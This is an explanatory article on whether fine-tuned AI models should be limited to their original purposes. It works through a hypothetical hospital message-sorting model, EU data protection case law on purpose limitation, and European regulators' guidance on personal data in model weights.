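# Should Fine-Tuned AI Models Be Bound to the Purposes They Were Built For?

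## Fine-tuned models, purposes and changes of use

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a particular task, subject or style. It lets a hospital or a law firm have a model suited to its own paperwork without paying to build one from scratch. The resulting model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it and use it for another purpose, often without new testing or anyone's permission. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about whether people should be free to reuse models in this way.

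### Models, contexts and tests

These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train the network on an enormous and varied collection of text or images to produce a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During this training, a language model repeatedly predicts the missing or next word, and its weights are adjusted slightly after each mistake.

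Fine-tuning continues from there with far fewer examples; a few hundred can be enough. The trainer supplies inputs with the desired outputs, and the software adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to those outputs. A general-purpose model keeps its broad internal representation of language through fine-tuning, so Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, still classify it as general-purpose. They contrast it with older kinds of systems, such as credit-scoring models, which developers usually rebuild from scratch for a new task. They add that the person doing the fine-tuning need not know how the base model was built, and that its builders need not know what anyone later does with it.

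People usually use a model through a product, such as GPT-5 through ChatGPT, and in a particular setting. That setting, called the deployment context, consists of the task, the users, the people the output affects, the inputs, the tools the model can operate and the surrounding institution. A change of use puts an existing model into a different deployment context and may leave its weights unchanged.

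A safety evaluation is a systematic check of a model or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities and the effects it may have. Evaluators might run the model on examples kept out of its training, ask specialists to try to provoke bad behaviour, or hold a trial with real users. In each case they have to choose inputs and a standard for a good result, and they usually base both choices on a particular context. Even within that context the results can mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

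### What "purpose" can mean

Whether a model is being used outside its purpose depends on what "purpose" means, and the word has several senses. It can mean the reason for collecting the training data, as in European data protection law, where the purpose limitation rule forbids organisations to process personal data in ways incompatible with the purposes they stated at collection. It can also mean the task the developers trained the model to do, or the use a seller declares. The EU AI Act uses the last sense, and its term "intended purpose" comes from product safety law, as CEE Legal Matters explained in *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*.

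Even in ordinary cases, people can use a model for something other than what it was trained to do. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper on public registers of AI models, gives the example of GPT-4, which its developers trained to predict the next word and people use to produce long stretches of text. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, took the provisional view that collecting data, developing a model and building an application on the model are separate purposes. On this view, one model can serve many purposes, such as answering customers' emails in one product and writing legal contracts in another.

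These senses diverged widely in the case of Crisis Text Line, a US charity that supports people in distress by text message. It uses machine learning to sort their messages by apparent urgency, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. In January 2018, as Reierson recounts in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, the for-profit company Loris.ai obtained a licence to use the charity's de-identified transcripts. Loris used them to build software that helps customer service agents read a customer's mood. The charity said that the data could not identify anyone and that texters had consented to its terms. It ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022 after critical press coverage, and one board member publicly called agreeing to it a mistake. This is only a partial parallel to reusing a model, because the charity shared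 data and not a finished model. But the criticism in the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* concerns whether people in a crisis can meaningfully consent, and nobody quoted there complains that the software worked badly.

### A hospital's message sorter

Imagine a hospital whose doctors cannot keep up with the messages patients send through its website. This problem is fairly common. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* (2024) reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. Nurses at the hospital mark a few thousand old messages as urgent or not urgent, and its engineers fine-tune a general-purpose language model to reproduce those marks. They test it on messages held back from training, find few errors, and use it to order the inbox for staff, who still read every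 message.

This hospital is invented, but it has close real counterparts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o using 280 messages from one health system in central Illinois, which they and the hospital's physicians labelled by hand. Averaged over ten rounds of training on nine tenths of the messages and testing on the rest, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 97.5% on urgency, and from 24% to 97.8% on getting the urgency and all the topic labels right together. The sample is small (97.5% of 280 leaves seven errors), and accuracy counts a missed chest pain and a needlessly flagged prescription refill as equal mistakes. Still, gains this large explain why a hospital would fine-tune a model. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic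 Data* (2026) reports a wider gap on urgency, using artificial messages. A small fine-tuned model scored 0.81 and a general model given only instructions scored 0.295, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

The hospital case includes all the senses of purpose, and they already differ. Patients wrote because they wanted medical help. The training rewarded agreement with the nurses, which is close to medical urgency but not the same as it. The hospital's paperwork describes a tool for sorting an inbox.

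In Move A, another hospital copies the model and uses it for the same job on different patients. This may be harmless, but Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* that clinicians' ideas of an "urgent" message vary with their specialty, their experience and whether they practise in the country or the city. They knew of no accepted scale of urgency outside emergency medicine, and worked with clinicians to devise one with six levels. Shifa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified how well their model would perform at other institutions.

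The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or outcomes on which developers trained and tested a model and those that occur in use. As a hypothetical example of one form, suppose the model catches 90% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At a hospital where one message in ten is urgent, a thousand messages produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones. At a hospital where one in fifty is urgent, they produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones. The model's error rates are the same at both hospitals, but two in three flags are correct at the first and only about one in four at the second.

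In Move B, the hospital and the patients stay the same, but the model now writes replies and sends them directly to patients. It can do this only because the engineers started from a model that generates text; a small classifier that outputs only a label could not. Shifa and colleagues already want their system to suggest responses as well as sort messages, and they mention automated replies to common non-urgent requests as a benefit. But the original test scored labels, so it gives almost no indication of how good such replies would be. The consequences of an error also change, because a sorting mistake delays a message that a nurse will eventually read, while a wrong reply reaches the patient without anyone checking it first.

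In Move C, the hospital passes the model to an insurer, which runs it over what applicants write about their health and treats a high urgency score as a sign of expensive illness to come. Insurers do use more conventional predictive scoring. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines Velogica, among other systems. Velogica predicts mortality or policy lapse, and its predictions help decide whether an applicant gets life insurance and at what price.

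### Failure and harmful success

The main worry about moves A and B is that the model will fail, for example by missing a heart attack at the new hospital or telling someone to wait when they shouldn't. Move C could also fail, since an urgency score might predict future claims poorly. The more distinctive worry about move C is that accurate scores would harm the people they identify. Those who are going to be ill would pay more for insurance or go without it, because of a model that learned from patients who were asking for help.

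The usual categories of AI risk don't fit this case well. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, and malicious use as deliberately using something to cause harm. The insurer's software operates as intended, and the insurer wishes nobody ill. The insurer could also argue that pricing by risk is its ordinary business and that healthy applicants benefit. Whether Move C wrongs anyone is therefore in dispute, unlike the harm of a missed heart attack. Developers have a related difficulty saying what their models are not for. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) examined model cards, the documents that describe models, and found that they place uses out of scope either because the developers did not design the model for them or because the stakes seem too high for AI. Deliberate misuse comes under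 a separate heading.

A new test deals well with the worry about failure. The second hospital can ask its nurses to mark several hundred of its own messages, then run the model on them and count the misses. For Move B, clinicians can grade a sample of draft replies before any patient sees one. They may do it badly or with too few examples, but they know what to look for. If the insurer runs the corresponding test, it will learn how well the scores predict claims, but a good result makes the worry about applicants worse.

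Something similar can happen inside medicine, where everyone involved means to help the patient. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects, for people with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model correctly predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, because fast-growing tumours kill sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

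The usual test does not reveal the mistake. In an invented example, half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. The centre then stops treating the second group, and that group's survival rate falls to 20%. The AUC, a standard measure of such models, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71. More patients die, but the model looks better because its use helped cause the outcome it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen for a whole class of models, and that high accuracy on past data, even from other institutions, does not guarantee that acting on the predictions will help anyone.

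A wider evaluation, such as a trial comparing patients' survival with and without the model, would have caught the radiotherapy error. An evaluator of Move C could likewise find out how many applicants lose cover and who they are. But that would not settle whether the loss is acceptable. If the insurer both runs the evaluation and sets the pass mark, the applicants have no say in either.

### Three candidate rules

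Under a rule of free reuse, anyone who lawfully holds a model may use it for any purpose, and the ordinary law on negligence, discrimination or insurance governs what they do with it. The Open Source Initiative includes this freedom in its definition of open source AI, under which users may use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". It expects this freedom to bring autonomy, transparency and easier collaborative improvement.

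Reuse after re-evaluation makes a change of use conditional on a safety evaluation in the new context. This fits the argument of Wang, Selbst and colleagues that testing a model apart from its use cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because those harms depend on the combination of model and use. Somebody has to decide how big a change must be to require a test (is a new ward enough? a new intake form?), who runs the test, and whether it measures anything beyond accuracy.

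Strict binding ties a model to its original purpose. Its main proponents here are the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), they worry that models trained on patients' data could end up being used in insurance scoring or in screening job applicants. One version of their rule, set out on their project's website, allows a model to be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Their example is a model trained on the speech of volunteer psychiatric patients to detect depression, which an insurer then obtains. Re-testing the model would not meet their objection, since they fear the insurer having a model that detects depression accurately.

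| Rule | Move A: another hospital | Move B: replies to patients | Move C: scoring applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reuse | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, within insurance and discrimination law |
| Reuse after re-evaluation | Goes ahead if the model sorts the new hospital's messages well enough | Goes ahead if the replies prove safe enough | Depends on whether the evaluation covers effects on applicants |
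| Strict binding | Depends on the wording of the purpose | Depends on the wording of the purpose | Stops |

The effect of strict binding depends heavily on how broadly the purpose is worded. If the purpose of the patients' messages was "the care of patients", Move B is arguably allowed, since patients wrote to get an answer, even though it is the move most likely to injure one of them directly. If the purpose was "sorting this hospital's messages by urgency", Move A is ruled out too, however well the model would work at the second hospital. A very narrow reading could rule out even the original sorter, because nobody writes to a doctor to supply training data.

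## What the EU Court of Justice has decided about reusing data for a new purpose

The idea of tying a model to its purpose comes from purpose limitation, a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted this rule in several cases referred by national courts. None of the cases below concerns a trained model, but they show that the rule leaves more room for new uses than its name suggests.

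### The rule and the five factors

Article 5(1)(b) GDPR requires personal data to be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bans further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. The ban does not cover new uses that are compatible, which include archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, subject to safeguards.

Article 6(4) sets out how to judge compatibility. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, has to take into account at least:

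- any link between the original purposes and the new ones;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include sensitive categories such as health, or criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences of the new processing for those people;
- the existence of appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

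The article does not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for compatibility. The controller makes the assessment itself but must be able to justify the result to a regulator or a court. If the new use is compatible, the controller does not need a separate legal basis for it. The test does not apply if the person consents to the new use or if the use is based on a law that is necessary and proportionate for certain public objectives.

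### Digi's forgotten test database

The CJEU discusses the test most fully in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), case C-77/21 (*Digi*). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security holes to report them, gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the hole, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the database and notified the Hungarian data protection authority.

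In May 2020 the authority fined Digi HUF 100 million (around €248,000). It found that Digi had breached purpose limitation, because the database had served no purpose for nearly 18 months. It also found a breach of storage limitation, the rule in Article 5(1)(e) that organisations may keep identifiable data only for as long as their purposes require. Digi challenged the decision before a Budapest court, which asked the CJEU whether storing the data in a second database broke either rule.

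The CJEU first held that any processing after the initial collection is "further" processing, even copying data within the same company. Compatibility matters only if the purpose has changed, and the parties disagreed about whether it had. Digi said the copy served the original purpose by keeping subscribers' data accessible until it had corrected the errors. The authority said testing was a separate purpose. The CJEU relied on the Budapest court's account, and compared testing and error correction with the original purpose of collection, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts.

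According to paragraph 36 of the judgment, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the further processing. They also keep later uses within what customers can legitimately expect. The link was clear in this case, because errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service subscribers pay for. The CJEU saw nothing in the file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the copying had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Budapest court to check. The tests could therefore be compatible with the original purpose.

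The court treated keeping the database after the tests differently. Processing that starts out lawful can become unlawful once the controller no longer needs the data, and Digi did not need the copy once the tests were over. The company said it had kept the copy through an oversight, which the court considered irrelevant.

In *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the lawyer Halász reports that the Budapest court followed this in March 2023, annulling the finding on purpose limitation and upholding the one on storage. Hungary's supreme court declined to hear Digi's further appeal, and the authority then set a new fine of HUF 80 million, partly because of a fixable vulnerability that had been known about for nine years. The Budapest court also remarked that meeting even one of the five factors may be enough. This is a generous reading, since Article 6(4) requires controllers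 to consider all five and the CJEU briefly addressed each one.

The hacker got in through a database that Digi was allowed to create because its purpose was compatible with the one the data was collected for. Only the rule limiting how long data may be kept required Digi to delete the database.

### Car advertisements and a building site

An earlier case from 2022, C-175/20, concerned how an organisation must state its purposes. The Latvian tax authority had ordered an online advertising company to hand over data on customers who were selling cars, either through direct access or in monthly deliveries. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not in principle prevent such orders, but that the data must be necessary for specific purposes and cover no longer a period than strictly necessary (Wahl, 2022, *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*). In *Digi*, the judges drew from this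 case the general rule that a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data and state them clearly. A hospital therefore could not collect patients' messages and decide afterwards that developing software had always been one of its purposes.

The judges did not examine in any depth how the tax authority meant to analyse the data. Mikiver and Siitam (2024), in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, point out that the authority wanted a large body of data in which to look for possible offenders and was not pursuing any particular offence. They treat the request for data and the mass analysis that follows as separate steps with separate legal problems, and a trained model would normally be part of the analysis.

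In the CJEU case *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (C-268/21, 2023), a Swedish builder sued a client for payment, and the client disputed the number of hours worked. The client asked for the site's electronic staff register. Swedish law requires the register so that tax inspectors can detect undeclared work, which had little to do with the payment dispute. The builder objected that using the register as evidence was inconsistent with its original purpose.

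The CJEU agreed that the purpose was different, but held that a controller may reuse data even for an incompatible purpose where a necessary and proportionate law protects an objective such as the proper conduct of court proceedings. It left the Swedish Supreme Court to decide whether Sweden's rules on evidence met that standard. It added that a court must weigh the interests of the workers in the register, who were not parties to the dispute and whose interests Swedish case law did not require judges to consider. The court must also consider whether less intrusive evidence, such as testimony from selected witnesses, would be enough. If it orders disclosure, it may have to hide names or forbid the parties to use the data for anything else. Such a ban resembles strict binding, but a judge imposes it on a particular recipient after allowing a new use.

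### Rulings from 2024 to 2026

The CJEU has added little on compatibility since then. IPCuria's *All preliminary rulings*, an index of its data protection rulings up to September 2025, lists only one judgment from 2024 or 2025 under purpose limitation, *MK v K GmbH* (2024, case C-65/23), though some entries have no subject labels. A German employer and its works council, which represents the staff, had agreed terms for using the personnel software Workday. According to LexBlog, the CJEU held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles and that national courts can review them in full. The CJEU reported that Germany's Federal Labour Court later awarded an employee €200 because the employer had transferred personal data to test the software. The facts are close to those of *Digi*, but the ruling concerns the limits on workplace agreements and does not decide whether testing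 software is compatible with the purposes for which an employer holds staff data.

On 18 June 2026 the CJEU decided *NTH Haustechnik* (C-484/24), another case about evidence. According to datenrecht.ch, a national court may use personal data that a party obtained in breach of the GDPR, and need not fully balance the interests for every item. This seems to require less of judges than the Swedish case did. Unlawful collection does not remove the court's own legal basis for using the data, according to ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The reasoning depends on a court's legal duty to assess evidence, so a company that obtains data or a model from someone else cannot simply rely on the ruling.

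The ruling closest to AI came from a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. A consumer organisation asked the court for an urgent ban, which it refused on 23 May. Based on a summary review, the court accepted that Meta had a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows processing without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it. The decision is final in the urgent proceedings, but the parties can still take the dispute to a full trial, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

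The Cologne judges barely discussed purpose limitation. They noted that the consumer organisation had not focused on it and that Meta had not relied on Article 6(4). They concluded that users could reasonably expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. For older posts, they thought the right to object gave users enough protection. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told them that people's expectations differ fundamentally between AI that improves a service they already use and a separate model available to anyone.

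The judges also separated training from use. They weighed how the training would affect the people in the posts, but set aside later wrongs such as disinformation because these were not yet foreseeable enough and could be challenged separately in court. The law professor Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, objects that nobody can assess the risks without knowing what the model is for. Meta's model is general-purpose, and others could use it in hiring or in official decisions. Her claim that the judgment's account of the facts omits intended use needs some qualification, because the judges described the chat assistant Meta wanted to offer when they assessed the company's interest. But they did not consider the uses that worry her. Pesch recounts that a second German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, dismissed a similar application in August 2025 for lack of urgency, so it did not rule on whether the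 training was lawful.

### The patient messages, factor by factor

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example collected its patients' messages to care for those patients. Training the sorter on the messages may already be a change of purpose. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, treat training, validating and applying a model as legally distinct stages, each of which may introduce a new purpose. Their examples come from sales, such as a shop that trains a recommender system on delivery addresses. The hospital's sorter would have a good chance of passing the test because it helps staff answer the same patients sooner, much as Digi's tests served the same subscribers.

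Suppose the hospital already plans, when it trains the model, to give the model to another hospital (Move A) or to an insurer that will score applicants (Move C). Suppose too that the patients have not consented and no special law applies. The timing matters because, if the hospital made the plan after training, handing over the model would involve the patients' data only if the model still contained some of it, which is disputed.

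The link in Move A is fairly close, since both hospitals want to find urgent messages quickly. But it is weaker than in *Digi*, where the new processing benefited the people whose data the company had copied. Patients at the first hospital gain nothing when the second one sorts its inbox. In Move C there is hardly any link. Urgent messages may well predict expensive illness, but that correlation does not connect the purpose of treating someone to the purpose of pricing insurance.

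As for context, patients write to a hospital in confidence and often because they have little choice. Many probably expect the hospital to learn from their messages, and some would expect it to share what it learned with other hospitals. The Hamburg commissioner's distinction counts somewhat against Move A, because the model leaves the service the patients use. It counts much more heavily against Move C, because someone who reports chest pain to a doctor does not expect the message to help an insurer set prices.

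Both moves involve health data, which Article 6(4) singles out, so the hospital needs a stronger case on the other compatibility factors than Digi did. Article 9 GDPR also prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

The factor on consequences concerns the people in the data, here the first hospital's patients, so it mostly leaves out the main harm of Moves A and C. In Move A, the sorter might miss a heart attack at the second hospital, but the victim's messages would not have been used in the training. In Move C, the applicants who pay more or lose cover are also mostly people outside the data. The factor does cover harm to a patient of the first hospital who later applies to the same insurer, or whose details leak out of the model.

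Safeguards help Move A considerably. The hospital can remove names before training, test whether the model reproduces messages, and contractually forbid the second hospital from using the model for anything else. The first two measures would also protect patients in Move C, but removing names from the training messages would not make an applicant's score any less damaging.

On balance, Move A is arguable and may well pass with good safeguards. Move C very probably fails, mainly because its purpose is too weakly linked to the original one and departs from what patients expected when they wrote. The loss to applicants adds almost nothing to that conclusion.

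### From data to models

In *Digi* the judges described the factors in this test as a balance between predictability for the people concerned and some flexibility for the controller. If lawmakers extended the test to models, a model could be used for new purposes that were close enough to the old one, and they could authorise others. This would be closer to reuse after an assessment than to strict binding, but the assessment would differ in kind from a safety evaluation.

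In Move A, the hospital could work through all five factors without running the sorter on any messages from the second hospital. It would have established that sharing the model was fair to the patients who wrote the training messages, but it would not know how many urgent messages the model misses there. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for some risky processing, but the Cologne court held that processing can be lawful even when a company has failed to carry out a required assessment.

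People who are later assessed with a model have rights under the GDPR over their own data, including rights concerning automated decisions. But purpose limitation does little to help the applicants in Move C. They send the insurer their health details so that it can decide whether to cover them and at what price, and it uses the details for that purpose.

The insurer could also avoid the problem with the patients' messages by training a similar model entirely on invented ones. The CJEU noted in the Swedish case that the GDPR's principles do not apply to anonymous information. There would be no patients' expectations to consider and no original purpose to compare with the new one, but the applicants would still get the same scores and pay the same prices.

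## How data protection regulators apply purpose limitation to AI models

After training its message sorter, the hospital could delete the patients' messages and keep only the model. The GDPR applies to the model itself only if the weights still contain personal data. In that case, giving the model to another hospital or an insurer means giving away patients' data. European regulators have disagreed about whether model weights contain personal data.

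### Personal data in the weights

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not contain personal data. These models learn numerical relationships between fragments of text called tokens, and the commissioner thought such numbers carry no information about any particular person. On this view, merely storing a model is not processing personal data, so people cannot demand to be erased from it, though they can make demands about the inputs and outputs of a product that uses it. The commissioner also argued that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, that does not make it unlawful for someone else to use it.

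The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave a less general answer that December. The Irish regulator had asked for its view because the national regulators had no common position. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice is plainly not anonymous. But the board thinks personal data can also remain "absorbed" in the weights of a model not designed to reveal it.

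A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. They should also allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model.

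The likelihood has to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, not just on average. Suppose a tester attacks a model trained on messages from 3,000 patients and recovers one patient's message. The success rate is only 0.03%, but the model has still exposed that patient's message.

A developer must support a claim that its model is anonymous with evidence. The EDPB lists evidence regulators may look at, including how the developer chose and filtered its data and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Developers can also test their models against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. With the hospital's sorter, this could reveal that someone had been a patient there. The EDPB cautions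 that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

The digital rights network EDRi doubted that regulators could apply such a fine distinction. Its policy adviser Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal told Euronews (2024) that giving national authorities wide discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. The industry association CCIA asked for more legal clarity.

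Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. According to the EDPB, regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people could attack the public model with unknown methods. A hospital may have good grounds to call its sorter anonymous while the model stays on the hospital's own computers, but it can't assume the same once it publishes the model.

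The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted for consultation in July 2026, explain that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. In the guidelines' example, a hospital sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify the patients.

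The example concerns records, but similar reasoning might apply to models. The sorter could be personal data for the hospital that trained it, which may still have the original messages, but anonymous for the hospital that receives a copy (Move A). The insurer in Move C would find it harder to argue that the sorter is anonymous. It already holds names and medical histories, and some of its applicants may be former patients of the hospital, so it could more easily match a leaked message to a person.

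### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The Irish regulator also asked whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. The EDPB answered with three scenarios that differ in whether the model still contains personal data and who uses the model.

When a company trains a model without a legal basis and then deploys it with personal data still in it, regulators decide case by case whether training and deployment have separate purposes and how far the breach affects the deployment. If the company relies on its legitimate interests for the deployment, the breach counts against the company, partly because people may not expect the further use of their data.

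When a different organisation acquires a model that retains personal data, regulators should consider whether it made an appropriate check that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. The organisation might ask where the data came from, whether they had leaked in a security breach, and whether a court or regulator had found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risks the new deployment poses to the people whose data trained the model. An insurer buying the hospital's sorter would therefore have to consider the risks to the hospital's patients, but this check does not cover the applicants it plans to score.

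In the remaining scenario, which is the most important for reuse, a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. If the developer can show that operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it. If the deployer feeds new personal data into the model, the GDPR applies to those data, but the developer's breach does not make the new processing unlawful. Regulators can punish developers for unlawful training and, in some cases, order them to erase a model.

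All three scenarios concern breaches of the lawfulness principle, typically the lack of a valid legal basis. The EDPB says that training may also infringe other parts of the GDPR, but it does not analyse those infringements here. The scenarios therefore do not directly cover a developer that breached only purpose limitation. In practice the two breaches often occur together, since a developer that reuses data for an incompatible purpose may well have no legal basis for doing so.

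### Reusing an anonymous model

Paragraph 17 of the opinion lists the compatibility of purposes among the provisions that the EDPB chose not to analyse. The EDPB says only that the five-factor compatibility test may be relevant to developing and deploying models, and that national regulators should assess whether it applies. This leaves open the main question for a model that does contain personal data, which is when a new use of the model counts as an incompatible use of the data.

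In 2026, the EDPB drafted guidance on collecting training data from websites. The single paragraph under the heading "Purpose limitation" in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) only restates the basic rule and refers readers to Opinion 28/2024. According to *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, however, the draft adds detail on how developers can describe a legitimate interest in a general-purpose model before they have decided on its final use. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October 2026.

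The position is clearer for an anonymous model. If the hospital trains its sorter lawfully and can show that nobody could get a patient's data out of it, selling a copy to an insurer transfers no personal data. The hospital therefore does not have to compare the insurer's purpose with the one for which patients wrote their messages.

The insurer must still comply with the GDPR when it runs the model on applicants' health details, and it must tell applicants what it is doing. But the applicants supplied those details for pricing, and the hospital's reason for building the model doesn't affect whether the insurer may use it.

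Regulators have a stronger case against the hospital if it was already considering a sale when it trained the model. The EDPB tells them to expect some detail about the purpose of each stage of development, which may include whether the developer intends to sell or distribute the model. A hospital that described its project as an internal sorting tool while negotiating with an insurer would have misstated its purpose. If the insurer's offer came later, the original statement was true when the hospital made it.

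As a result, the more effectively a developer protects the people in its training data, the less the GDPR restricts reuse of the model. This makes sense if the law is meant to protect those people, because an anonymous model can no longer expose their messages. Defenders of the present rules could add that insurance and discrimination law are better suited to regulating how insurers treat applicants. But this limit on the GDPR's reach means that purpose limitation cannot serve as a general control on the reuse of models.

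### How specific a purpose has to be

Developers of general-purpose models often don't know how people will use their models, which makes it difficult to state a purpose. The UK regulator, the ICO, deals with this by treating building a model and building an application on it as separate stages with different purposes. It kept this position in December 2024 after its consultation. For each stage, it wants organisations to work out which data they need, whether the use is lawful and whether people would expect it.

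A developer that wants to use the same training data for a second model must also consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The ICO considers what people reasonably expected when the processing of their data began to be a key factor. It thinks organisations that have a direct relationship with those people, as a hospital does with its patients, may find this easier to assess.

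France's data protection authority, the CNIL, links development and use more closely. If a developer builds a system for one known use, the purpose of that use also determines the purpose of development. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to develop software that measures crowding. If measuring crowding is a specific and legitimate purpose, so is collecting the photographs to develop that software. A developer can also specify several uses from the start.

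The two regulators differ less in practice than they first appear to, because the CNIL also treats development and deployment as separate operations and requires a legal analysis of each. Under its approach, though, the hospital could hardly describe training the sorter as open-ended research into language, because it already knew that it wanted to sort its inbox, and that would be the purpose of the training.

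For general-purpose systems, the CNIL instead requires developers to state the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. It would accept "Development of a voice recognition model capable of identifying a speaker", followed by other capabilities such as recognising the speaker's language or age. It rejects "Development of a generative AI model" because this names no capabilities, and "Development of a model to identify a person's age" because this omits the type of model. The ICO similarly expects developers to struggle to justify a purpose as broad as developing a generative AI model.

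The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that purpose limitation suits organisations that fine-tune models for particular tasks but not makers of general-purpose models. The ICO acknowledges that purposes are harder to define early in development than close to deployment, but it expects developers to consider what kinds of deployment could result and what functions the model will have. The EDPB likewise thinks some of the context should already be clear even when a developer cannot yet state the final purpose.

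These answers let a general-purpose developer comply by listing capabilities instead of a use. For example, the CNIL accepts the purpose of developing a large language model that can answer questions, write letters and classify text, and its list of capabilities ends with "etc." Sorting another hospital's messages and scoring insurance applicants are both ways of classifying text, and replying to patients is a way of answering questions. A developer could therefore state this purpose truthfully without ruling out Move A, B or C.

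The CNIL advises developers to do more than make such a statement. It says they should remind users to define their own purposes as precisely as possible. It also recommends that developers consider the risks of known or reasonably possible deployments, including those for which another organisation would be responsible. As good practice, they can list the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, any functions they have excluded by design, and the conditions of use. Following all this advice would give prospective users a fair idea of what the model was for, but most of it is voluntary.

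The think tank is right that the principle fits fine-tuning better, because the hospital knows what it wants the sorter to do. But the hospital's stated purpose covers only the few thousand messages it added. Somebody else trained the base model on other data for other purposes, and may have got that data from a third organisation. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB says that an organisation that scrapes data is in principle not responsible for a separate developer's reuse of it.

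### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR is closer to a safety evaluation. It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article's examples include large-scale processing of health data, and automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions about them. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks.

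Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires the controller to review, where necessary, whether the processing still conforms to the data protection impact assessment. The controller must do this at least when the risk changes. This is the closest the GDPR comes to requiring a re-evaluation when the use changes.

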